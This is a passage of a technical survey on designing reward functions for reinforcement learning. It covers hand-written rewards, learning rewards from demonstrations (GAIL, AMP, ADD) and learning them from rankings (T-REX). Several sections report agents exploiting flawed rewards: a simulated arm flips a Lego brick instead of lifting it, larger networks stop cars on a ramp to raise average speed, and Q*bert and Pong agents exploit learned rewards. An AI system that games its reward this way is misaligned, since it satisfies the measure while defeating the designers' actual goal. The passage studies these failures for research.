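Reading a formula without doing the sums is much less reliable. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed eleven practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, mostly written by participants in the earlier study, and asked which reward in each pair better matched an expert's ranking of twelve recorded runs. From the formulas and recordings alone, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, and six of the eleven did no better than chance. When they also had a score for how closely each reward's returns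 matched the expert's ranking, they picked the better reward 93 percent of the time. The study is small, but its rewards had only four numbers each, whereas a walking robot's reward may have fifteen terms.

### The upside-down brick

A single wrong measurement can also spoil a reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added rewards for intermediate steps: 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres, and 1 for stacking it, with smaller increases as the hand or brick got closer to its target.

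In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that Popov and colleagues had based the reward on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, which is much easier than picking the brick up. No one would think of telling a person that the top face must be above the bottom one, or that the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description would also require both.

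Popov and colleagues report two other failures from the same project. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the reward for grasping but made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. They eventually found a reward that worked, and their trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of a thousand random starting positions.

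Similar faults remain in the hand-written rewards of current benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards. In a different benchmark, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the hand-written reward even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

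### Better agents can do worse

The arm learned to flip the brick early enough for its designers to notice, but some faults stay hidden until a more capable agent is trained. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards for an Atari game and for simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and diabetes treatment. For each one they also wrote a "true" reward, which the agent never received. They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on the faulty rewards and measured both rewards.

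In one simulation, cars join a highway from a side road, and the agent controls some of them. The true aim includes a short average commute, but the faulty reward function rewards high average speed. With small networks, the two goals nearly match, and the agent's cars merge, slowing the others slightly. Larger networks learn to stop the agent's cars on the ramp, which raises the average speed by letting highway traffic flow freely, but the stopped cars never finish their commute.

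In five of the nine cases, true performance fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*. In the outbreak simulation, where the reward left out political consequences, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but such early restrictions might have caused unrest in a real city.

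Pan and colleagues made the rewards faulty on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers fail. Some of the faults were harmless. An agent rewarded for surviving without shooting in the Atari game still scored more points with a larger network, because it survived longer and passed more checkpoints. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

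The sudden drops are especially hard to catch by trial and error. A designer who tests a reward with a small network would see the cars merge and find nothing to fix. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers also tend to train the final agent longer than the agents they test with. In the Atari game, a reward with one weight set too low led to better play at first but worse play after more training. A faulty reward can also look right in the data, since most of Pan and colleagues' faulty rewards rose and fell with the true one. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they tested did little better than guessing on at least one task.

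### What the work costs

Few researchers have measured how long designers spend on a reward. The most direct attempt is *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018). Participants adjusted the weights of a reward with sliders until it produced a path they had been shown. Getting one reward to work in several layouts was frustrating, because a change that fixed one layout often broke another. When participants wrote a separate reward for each layout and an algorithm combined them, they needed 51.4 percent less time on average, and the result came closer to the best possible behaviour in new layouts. The time saved may differ for an engineer who has to work out the desired behaviour first.

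For full-sized tasks, the evidence on effort is mostly remarks by the people who did the work. Popov and colleagues write that a suitable reward for a complex task "may require considerable effort and experimentation". *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes the reward behind a superhuman racing agent as "meticulously designed over time" by reinforcement learning experts and game designers. Neither source gives the hours spent. For a simulated backflip, there is a comparison of the time spent writing a reward with the time spent giving feedback, but that is a single task.

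Training runs are easier to count. In the Hungry Thirsty experiments, training one agent with a modern algorithm took 3 to 11 minutes. Seo and colleagues train a humanoid in 15 minutes, and at that speed forty revisions would take ten hours of computing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also allowed forty training runs for a full automated search, in which a language model rewrites the reward. *R^2E* (2026), another automated system, trains 80 policies in five rounds. On four graphics cards, the whole search takes one and a half to two hours for a simple arm or a walking robot, and 6 to 12 hours for a multi-fingered robot hand.

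These figures are for simulated robots. Popov and colleagues estimated that learning to stack bricks from scratch would take sixteen real arms almost ten hours, and changing the reward could mean doing it again. Most designers therefore train in simulation, but they still need to make revisions on hardware. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find an error in the simulation, correct it and retrain, until the policy is reliable.

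A reward may also need measurements that the robot cannot make. The simulator provides the exact positions of both Lego bricks, but Popov and colleagues note that a laboratory would need extra equipment to find them. If all the training happens in simulation, only the policy has to work without this information. But a robot that keeps learning in the real world also needs its reward computed there, which is why Bohlinger and Peters based theirs on readings from an acceleration sensor. None of these papers gives the price of the extra sensors.

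Moving a reward to a new robot can mean retuning it, as with ANYmal's torque penalties on the A1, or changing almost nothing, as with the humanoid reward of Seo and colleagues. Seo and colleagues deliberately looked for terms that would transfer, and their reward worked with three algorithms. This need not conflict with the near-zero correlations in Hungry Thirsty, which came from thousands of arbitrary combinations of numbers. Their success shows that a designer can aim for transfer, but one case doesn't show that most rewards transfer well.

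When a reward does transfer, many teams can reuse it instead of designing their own. To train a real humanoid to copy human motion, Seo and colleagues took the structure of their reward from an earlier project, BeyondMimic. The robot learned to dance for more than two minutes, lift a box and push an object. The team has also published its code, so others with the same robot can start with a reward that already works.

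## Can a reward be learned from demonstrations alone?

A recording of someone doing a task shows what they did but contains no rewards. DeepMimic supplies a reward by scoring a character on its distance from the recording, with a formula that a designer has tuned. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to avoid such a formula by assuming that the person was maximising some reward and searching for a reward function that would explain their choices.

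### Matching what the expert does on average

Driving is a good candidate for this approach, according to Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Plenty of people drive well, but it is hard to write down exactly how a driver trades speed against distance from other cars. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows:

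*R*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …

Each feature φ measures one thing about the state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. The algorithm has to find the weights *w*.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's return depends only on how much of each feature it collects on average over a run. These averages are the policy's *feature expectations*. If the agent's feature expectations equal the expert's, the agent gets the same return as the expert under any weights, including the true ones. The agent can therefore do as well as the expert without anyone learning the expert's reward.

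The algorithm repeats two steps. It picks the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then trains a new policy to maximise the reward those weights define. It stops when no weights leave the expert clearly ahead.

Suppose an expert driver spends 50 seconds of every minute in the right-hand lane and never tailgates. The designer has chosen two features, seconds in the right-hand lane and seconds of tailgating. The agent starts with a poor policy, under which it spends 20 seconds of every minute in the right-hand lane and 12 tailgating.

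1. The expert keeps right more and tailgates less, so the first guess rewards the right-hand lane and penalises tailgating. The agent learns to stay in the right-hand lane for all 60 seconds and never tailgate.
2. The agent now keeps right more than the expert does. The next guess puts a mild penalty on the right-hand lane and a heavy one on tailgating, and the agent learns to keep left and never tailgate.
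3. No weights now put the expert ahead of all three policies. An agent that keeps right on five trips out of six and left on the sixth spends 50 seconds of the average minute in the right-hand lane and never tailgates, just like the expert.

This agent earns the same return as the expert, whatever the expert's weights are. But it doesn't drive like the expert on any single trip, and neither guess has to resemble the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng show that the algorithm finishes in a few rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, but acknowledge that it may never recover the expert's reward.

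### Allowing for mistakes

Many different mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations, and many different rewards could explain them. Real drivers also take wrong turns, so there may be no sensible reward under which everything they did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems by treating the demonstrator's choices as partly random. When each action has a predictable result, the probability that a driver takes a path ζ is

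*P*(ζ) = exp(θ · *f*(ζ)) / *Z*

Here *f*(ζ) lists the feature totals along the path and θ lists their weights, so θ · *f*(ζ) is the reward for the whole path. *Z* is the sum of exp(θ · *f*) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. If there are only two routes and one scores a point higher, the driver takes it 73 percent of the time. A wrong turn therefore makes a reward function less probable without ruling it out. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the right feature averages, so it builds in the fewest assumptions about the driver beyond those averages.

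The algorithm searches for the weights θ that make the recorded paths most probable. It compares each feature's average in the recordings with the model's predicted average. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight for motorways. At the best fit the two averages are equal, so this method matches feature expectations too. An early application used more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with features such as road type and number of lanes.

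Both methods needed a designer to choose the features. In a small grid, an algorithm can give every state its own reward, but a robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so most states it reaches will not appear in any demonstration. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that researchers replaced the list of rewards with a weighted sum of chosen features, which gives a reward even to states that nobody has visited. This also keeps the number of demonstrations needed manageable, because that number grows with the number of features rather than states.

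The data determine the sign and size of each weight, but the designer still decides which features to measure. If taxi drivers avoid a street because of its potholes and none of the features records potholes, the fitted model will put the weight on another feature, perhaps the number of lanes. The algorithm also has to solve a new planning or reinforcement learning problem each time the weights change, which takes a long time for a robot with many joints.

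### A classifier as the reward

The weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm work as a classifier. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on the method, describes each round as building a classifier that separates the expert from all the agent's policies so far, then searching for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. *Adversarial imitation* replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, called the discriminator, and trains it a little at a time alongside the policy.

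Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, give its formulas. The discriminator *D* receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they come from a demonstration. Training minimises

−E(demonstrations)[log *D*(*s*, *a*)] − E(agent)[log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))]

where E is an average over the data named in brackets. The loss is small when *D* is close to 1 for the demonstrations and close to 0 for the agent. The agent's reward is −log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)), which is about 0.1 when *D* is 0.1, 0.7 when it is 0.5 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. As the agent gets better at imitating, the discriminator trains on its latest attempts and has to find subtler differences.

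GAIL in its original form needs to know the demonstrator's actions. Motion capture doesn't provide them, because it records where a person's limbs were and not what their muscles did. For their method, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), Peng and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator two successive states, *s* and *s*′, instead of a state and an action. They also changed the loss, because GAIL's can leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from when the discriminator is very sure of its answers. AMP's discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the character's own:

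E(recordings)[(*D*(*s*, *s*′) − 1)²] + E(character)[(*D*(*s*, *s*′) + 1)²] + (*w*/2) E(recordings)[‖∇*D*‖²]

The last term is a *gradient penalty*, with *w* set to 10. It penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output near recorded movements, because such changes would push the policy past those movements. Without this term, the character's performance fluctuated widely during training.

The discriminator's output then determines the *style reward*:

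*r*(style) = max[0, 1 − 0.25(*D*(*s*, *s*′) − 1)²]

An output of 1 gives a reward of 1, and an output of −1 gives 0. Between these, the reward depends on how common a movement is in the recordings compared with the character's behaviour. If it is equally common in both, the loss is lowest when *D* is 0 (ignoring the gradient penalty), and the reward is 0.75. If the movement is three times as common in the recordings, *D* is 0.5 and the reward rises to 0.94. If it is three times as common in the character's behaviour, *D* is −0.5 and the reward drops to 0.44. The character therefore gets more reward by making a movement more often until it is as common as in the recordings.

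The recordings show how to move but not where to go, so AMP adds a hand-written task reward:

*r* = *w*(task) *r*(task) + *w*(style) *r*(style)

Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for all their tasks. In one task, a humanoid had to hit a target some distance away. Some recordings showed walking and others punching, but none showed both. The humanoid learned to walk up to the target and punch it. With DeepMimic, someone would have had to choose which recording to follow at each moment.

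The recordings also limited what the task reward could achieve. When the task was to move at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second, a humanoid trained on 56 clips of walking, jogging and running earned 90 percent of the maximum task return. One trained only on walking clips earned 46 percent, because it kept walking even when the task required running.

Peng and colleagues also trained characters with the style reward alone, on one recording at a time, so the whole reward came from a demonstration. DeepMimic's hand-written reward gave a smaller position error than the style reward on 18 of 20 motions, though many of the differences were only a few centimetres. AMP's humanoid didn't learn a front flip and just shuffled forward without falling.

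Even in these runs, the designers chose what the discriminator could observe. They gave it the velocity of the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out the velocities, a character meant to roll along the ground tended to hold a fixed pose there instead.

### Four and a half seconds of a dog

AMP began as an animation method, and Escontrela and colleagues used it to replace the A1's thirteen style terms. Their 4.5 seconds of recordings show the German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They trained the policy in simulation for 16 hours on one graphics card, the equivalent of about 4.2 years of experience, and then ran it on the real robot.

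The table compares the learned style reward with the thirteen hand-written terms in simulation. Cost of transport again measures energy use.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed, learned style reward | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Actual speed, hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Cost of transport, learned style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
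| Cost of transport, hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

The average speed error was 0.06 metres per second with both rewards, though the robot was always a little slow with the learned reward and always a little fast with the other. The learned reward reduced the cost of transport by 21 to 32 percent. The robot also changed gait with speed, as dogs do, pacing at 1 metre per second and cantering at 2, although the reward had no term for either gait.

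Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy savings to the dog, whose movement evolved over millions of years to be efficient. That makes the result weaker evidence for the method than it first appears. In *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, a survey of methods that learn from recorded motion, Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) warn that an energy-efficient policy often reflects the quality of the demonstrations rather than the algorithm. The hand-written reward also penalizes torque, and an engineer who wanted a more efficient gait could have increased that penalty. The experiment does show that a few seconds of recording can replace thirteen tuned reward terms.

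Escontrela and colleagues still used the two hand-written terms for following commands as the task reward. They gave the style reward a weight of 0.65 and the task reward a weight of 0.35, so a gain of 0.1 in the style reward offsets a loss of 0.19 in the task reward. A person still has to set this trade-off by hand, though there is now only one to set instead of thirteen.

They also had to fit the dog's movements to the robot. The raw data are the positions of points on the dog's body over time. The team adapted these to the A1's proportions, calculated the joint angles that would produce them, and worked out the velocities between frames. They also chose how much to vary the friction, the robot's mass and its motor strength in simulation, as with any policy meant for a real robot.

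Sometimes engineers can make a demonstration without a person or an animal. Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a four-legged robot on wheels that can stand up on its hind legs. Their hand-written reward for sitting back down worked in simulation, but the landing overloaded the real robot's knees. They recorded the robot standing up, reversed the recording and used it as a demonstration of sitting down. The robot learned to squat before tipping forward, which softened the landing. They had no such demonstration for standing up, and the reward for it had six hand-written terms.

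### Learning how to combine the errors

AMP rewards general resemblance to the recordings, which doesn't help an animator who needs one particular vault copied frame by frame. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADD, which, like DeepMimic, compares the character with the matching moment of the recording. ADD replaces DeepMimic's weights and scales with a discriminator that learns how to combine the errors.

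At each step, ADD subtracts the character's features from the recording's. This gives a list of differences, Δ, covering positions, rotations and speeds. A perfect copy would give a list of zeros. The discriminator learns to output 1 for that list and 0 for the lists the character produces, by maximising

log *D*(0) + E(character)[log(1 − *D*(Δ))] − λ × gradient penalty

The character's reward is −log(1 − *D*(Δ)), as in GAIL. The list of zeros is the only positive example the discriminator receives. Without the gradient penalty, the discriminator could output 1 for exactly zero and 0 for everything else, so a small error would earn no more than a large one. The penalty makes the output change gradually, so smaller errors earn more.

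The importance of each error can change during training, whereas DeepMimic's weights stay fixed. Once the character moves its arms correctly, their position no longer helps the discriminator distinguish its movements from a perfect copy, so the discriminator has to rely on the remaining errors.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated humanoid. The table gives the average position error in centimetres for some of the motions.

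| Motion | DeepMimic | AMP | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| Spin kick | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Backflip | 11.1 | 26.7 | 6.2 |
| Vault over boxes | 22.3 | 21.4 | 3.0 |
| Climb | 6.6 | 18.5 | 4.6 |
| Side flip | 13.8 | 38.7 | 14.5 |
| Roll | 11.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Over an hour of mixed motion | 2.9 | 43.8 | 2.8 |

AMP was bound to do badly here because it doesn't try to match the recording moment by moment. ADD had a smaller position error than DeepMimic on nine of the 15 tests and a larger one on five, and the two tied on walking. The biggest difference was on the vault, where DeepMimic's character tripped over the boxes and then ran in place. DeepMimic also needed careful retuning when Zhang and colleagues moved from the humanoid to a robot with a different body.

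ADD failed to reproduce some motions. The character lay down and got up again instead of rolling, and it stayed on its feet instead of doing a side flip. Ending an attempt when the pose strays too far might help with both, but Zhang and colleagues left that rule out of these tests. ADD was also far less accurate than DeepMimic at running, because the character's overall position drifted from the recording's. Position accounts for only three of the many numbers the discriminator receives, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient penalty prevents it from giving them enough emphasis.

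ADD removes the need to choose weights and tolerances, but a designer still has to list the errors. In one experiment, which used no demonstration, Zhang and colleagues took a version of Rudin and colleagues' walking reward with twelve objectives, gave each objective a target value, and used the discriminator to combine the errors. A simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, lifted its feet higher and took longer, smoother strides than with the hand-tuned weights, but followed the commanded speed slightly less well.

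Setting reward weights by hand gets harder as the body gets more complicated. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used ADD to train a simulated human body with about 700 muscles. The average joint-angle error was at most 2 degrees in walking and at most 7 degrees across a set of harder movements that included cartwheels and backflips.

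### When the discriminator is too good

Early in training, a robot's movements look nothing like the recordings. The discriminator soon learns to output −1 for all of them, which makes the style reward zero. The robot then earns no more for a stumble that is nearly a step than for a collapse. Li and colleagues call this *discriminator saturation* and consider it especially harmful on difficult tasks such as walking over rough ground, where the robot most needs guidance.

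Faults in the recordings can make saturation worse. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a discriminator can use faults such as sliding or sinking feet to tell the recordings from the robot's behaviour. A simulated robot can't put its foot through the floor, so it can't remove this difference however well it moves.

Their solution is to train two policies at once. One copies the recordings as closely as the robot's body allows, and the discriminator uses its movements as the positive examples. The other learns the actual task, with a reward for resembling the first. In simulation, this gave a lower position error than AMP on 7 of 12 motions. Cartwheels and kicks improved most, while running and walking, which the robot could already copy, improved little or not at all.

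The difference was larger when the task reward was very simple. A humanoid rewarded only for an upright trunk and stable standing had to learn to get up from the floor, with one recording as a guide. With AMP, it got stuck bent over and propped on its head. With the new method, a real 42-kilogram robot got up. In another test, it climbed a 56-centimetre box after training on a recording of a 40-centimetre climb.

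The method still depends heavily on hand-written rewards. The policy that copies the recordings is trained with a six-term tracking reward much like DeepMimic's. In the real-robot experiments, both policies also receive nine penalties on things like joint torque, jerky actions and sliding feet. Four years earlier, Escontrela and colleagues had replaced such penalties with a discriminator trained on a few seconds of dog movements, so whether a discriminator is enough without them seems to depend on the robot and the task.

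The reward also keeps changing, because the discriminator retrains on the policy's latest behaviour. A movement that earned a high reward an hour ago may earn a low one now. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) shows an AMP character that learns a stylised walk, gets visibly worse at it partway through training, and later recovers, so stopping training at the wrong moment would leave an engineer with a bad policy.

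Diwan and colleagues avoid this by finishing the reward before training the policy. They add varying amounts of random noise to copies of the recorded movements and train a network to measure how close a movement is to the original data. Policy training starts with the version of the reward based on the noisiest copies, which can usefully guide even a very poor policy, and moves to stricter versions as the policy improves. The reward is more stable, but the movement isn't clearly better than AMP's, with comparable results on several measures.

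Adversarial methods also give the designer little control over which movements the agent copies. A policy can score well with the discriminator while reproducing only a small part of the recorded behaviour, a failure known as *mode collapse*. Peng and colleagues note that the omitted part may contain a better way to do the task. Vollenweider and colleagues add that when two recordings show different ways of doing the same thing, a policy trained with AMP may learn only the easier one or a blend of the two. They gave each style its own discriminator and added an input to the policy that selects the style. This lets the designer choose the style, but someone has to sort the recordings by style first.

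Li and colleagues argue that adversarial methods have hidden weights of their own, because the units and scaling of the discriminator's inputs affect which differences it detects most easily. The discriminator also misses real differences if it has too few inputs, and saturates sooner if it has too many.

AMP's usual inputs describe how a body moves but leave out the forces involved, which matter a great deal when someone has just pushed a humanoid. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave the discriminator momentum, the forces on the feet and the timing of each footfall instead of joint angles. In simulation, the robot withstood pushes 16.7 percent stronger than with AMP, by the paper's measure, and recovered in about half the time. Lee and colleagues calculated the forces, rather than recording them, using a simplified physical model and a set pattern of footfalls for each gait. The method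 therefore still depends on engineering knowledge, which enters through the data instead of the reward formula.

The 700-muscle body shows that a recording of movement may not determine the muscle activity behind it. Policies trained only to copy a person's walk reproduced it accurately, but their muscle activity correlated only 0.48 on average with measurements from real muscles. Wei and colleagues raised this to 0.97 by adding a term that rewards agreement with those measurements. The difference would matter in a study of muscle strain, though not in an animated film.

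### Copying the demonstrator's faults

All of these methods treat the demonstrations as the standard. If the German Shepherd had been limping, the A1 would have earned more style reward for limping than for walking evenly. A task reward can counteract such a fault, but how much depends on its weight. The humanoid trained on walking clips didn't run, even though it had a task reward for moving faster.

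Occasional mistakes have little effect on the maximum entropy model, because one wrong turn in a thousand trips barely changes the averages. But the model can't be used to detect a mistake that everyone makes. If every taxi driver overlooks a quick side street, the fitted reward for that street will be low, and a navigation system built on it would send people on a slower route. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only performance close to the expert's. To deliberately do better than the expert, an algorithm needs some sign of which demonstrations are worse than others, which unlabelled recordings don't provide.

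## How does ranked data yield a reward?

If someone ranks ten clumsy attempts at a task, the differences between the worst and the best indicate what counts as improvement. A reward that captures those differences may give an even higher score to an attempt better than all ten.

### Turning an order into numbers

A ranking contains no numbers, so the algorithm needs a rule that connects it to a reward function. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It gives the probability that trajectory B is better than trajectory A as

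*P*(B better than A) = exp(*R*(B)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))]

where *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the returns that the reward function predicts. This is the maximum entropy model's formula for a driver with only two routes to choose from.

If the predicted returns are 2 for the worse trajectory and 3 for the better one, the probability of the correct order is 20.1 / (7.4 + 20.1), or 0.73. The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.31. If training widens the gap between the returns from 1 to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

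| Better trajectory's predicted return minus the worse one's | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the reward function to minimize the total loss over all pairs. Each pair raises the reward for states in the better trajectory and lowers it for states in the worse one, so a state equally common in both is unaffected. These changes are scaled by 1 minus the probability in the table. A pair that the reward function ranks incorrectly by one point therefore has about fifteen times the influence of a pair it ranks correctly by three.

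The loss also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, a useless solution that is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning because it makes any demonstration optimal. With ranked data, this reward has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, and almost any sensible reward has a lower loss.

The ranking doesn't determine the overall level of the reward. When the algorithm compares segments of equal length, adding 5 to the reward for every state raises both returns by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. But an agent that can prolong or cut short a run will behave very differently if an ordinary step gives a small positive reward than if it gives a small negative one.

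### From twelve poor games to a better one

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method built on this loss. Their tests included Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

1. They recorded twelve games by partly trained agents and ranked them from worst to best. The best game scored 32 points.
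2. They drew 6,000 pairs of segments. For each pair, they picked two games, cut a segment of 50 to 100 observations from one and an equally long segment from the other, and labelled the segment from the higher-ranked game as better.
3. They trained a neural network that looks at four successive screen images and outputs a reward. The sum of its outputs over a segment is the predicted return that goes into the loss.
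4. They stopped training the network and used its output as the reward for a new agent, which learned by ordinary reinforcement learning over 50 million frames. The agent never received the game's score.

The new agent averaged 221 points.

Some of the labels in the second step are wrong, because a dull stretch of a good game can be paired with a lucky stretch of a bad one. Brown and colleagues accepted these errors to get more data. Twelve games give only 66 pairs of whole games but many thousands of pairs of segments.

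Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, T-REX needs only one round of reinforcement learning, because it learns the whole reward from recordings before any agent starts to train. It also doesn't need a record of which buttons the player pressed.

### What the researchers still supplied

These rewards also drew on knowledge beyond the ranking. In step two, Brown and colleagues required the segment from the better game to start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. Without this rule, the training data might pair the end of a bad Breakout game, when many bricks are gone, with the start of a good one, when the wall is intact, and the network might learn that an intact wall is better. The rule improved the results, but it favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, which suits Breakout better than a game where a player can lose progress.

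They also hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the score and ignore the play. In some games they covered other parts of the screen too, such as the oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest and the lower half of the dashboard in the racing game Enduro. Choosing what to cover required knowing which parts of each display indicate how well the player is doing. Enduro agents trained on rewards learned from short segments scored no points, so for this game the researchers compared nearly complete races with most of the frames removed.

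For three simulated robots, the final reward was only partly learned, since it included a hand-written penalty on joint torque. The robots did not learn to move forward from the penalty alone, so the learned part was necessary.

In the main experiments, the rankings came from the true score or reward, not from human judgment. This was a reasonable way to test whether a correct ranking is enough, but it leaves open how well the method works for tasks that have no score.

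### What T-REX achieved in 2019

The table gives the results for all eight Atari games. The last two columns are from a later test in which crowd workers compared the games.

| Game | Best of 12 demonstrations | T-REX, true ranking | Crowd labels that were correct | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
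| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. This was a large advance at the time. GAIL, the adversarial method, was given better demonstrations and the player's actions, but it scored above the average demonstration given to T-REX only in Space Invaders.

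Each T-REX score comes from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score. Someone with only a ranking would have to choose a run some other way or accept an average result.

The individual games also show that a high score doesn't always mean a good reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the agent scored forty times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the agent lost by a smaller margin than in any demonstration, but the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. In Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls and rescues people, the agent scored zero.

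T-REX also struggled with mazes when Brown and colleagues trained it on recordings of novice human players. It beat the best novice's score in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But in the maze game Ms Pacman it averaged 551 points against the best novice's 1,360, and in Montezuma's Revenge it again scored zero.

The robot results depended just as much on the task. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, travelled 15.1 units after T-REX had learned from demonstrations that reached at most 3.7. An agent trained on the true reward reached 15.9. But Ant, a four-legged robot, travelled only 7.3 units, although its best demonstration reached 54.6.

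### When the ranking is wrong

People make mistakes when they compare trajectories, so Brown and colleagues also tested how much error T-REX tolerates by randomly swapping neighbours in a correct ranking of Hopper's runs. T-REX performed reasonably well until about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some errors because it never gives an order a probability of 1, and the reward is fitted to a wrong label together with all the correct ones that involve similar states.

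To test T-REX with human judges, the researchers showed crowd workers two demonstrations of an Atari game side by side and asked which was better. They collected six answers per pair, used the most common one, and dropped the pair if there was a tie or if most workers were unsure. The remaining labels were correct for 63 to 88 percent of pairs in seven games and for 59 percent in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

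The share of correct labels doesn't explain why the agent failed in some games and not others. In Beam Rider, more than a third of the labels were wrong, yet the agent did as well as it did with the true ranking. In Pong, only a fifth were wrong, but the agent did worse than the best demonstration. Misranking two nearly equal demonstrations probably does less harm than misranking a good one and a bad one, but the experiment did not test the two kinds of mistake separately.

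Later projects use the same loss when only some of their data is ranked or the rankings are of uncertain quality. In *TROFI* (2025), the researchers rank part of a fixed collection of trajectories, fit a reward to that part, and use the reward to label the rest, so an agent can learn from the whole collection. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a version for business software agents, which uses noisy comparisons or ratings of their past runs.

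### When can a learned reward beat the demonstrator?

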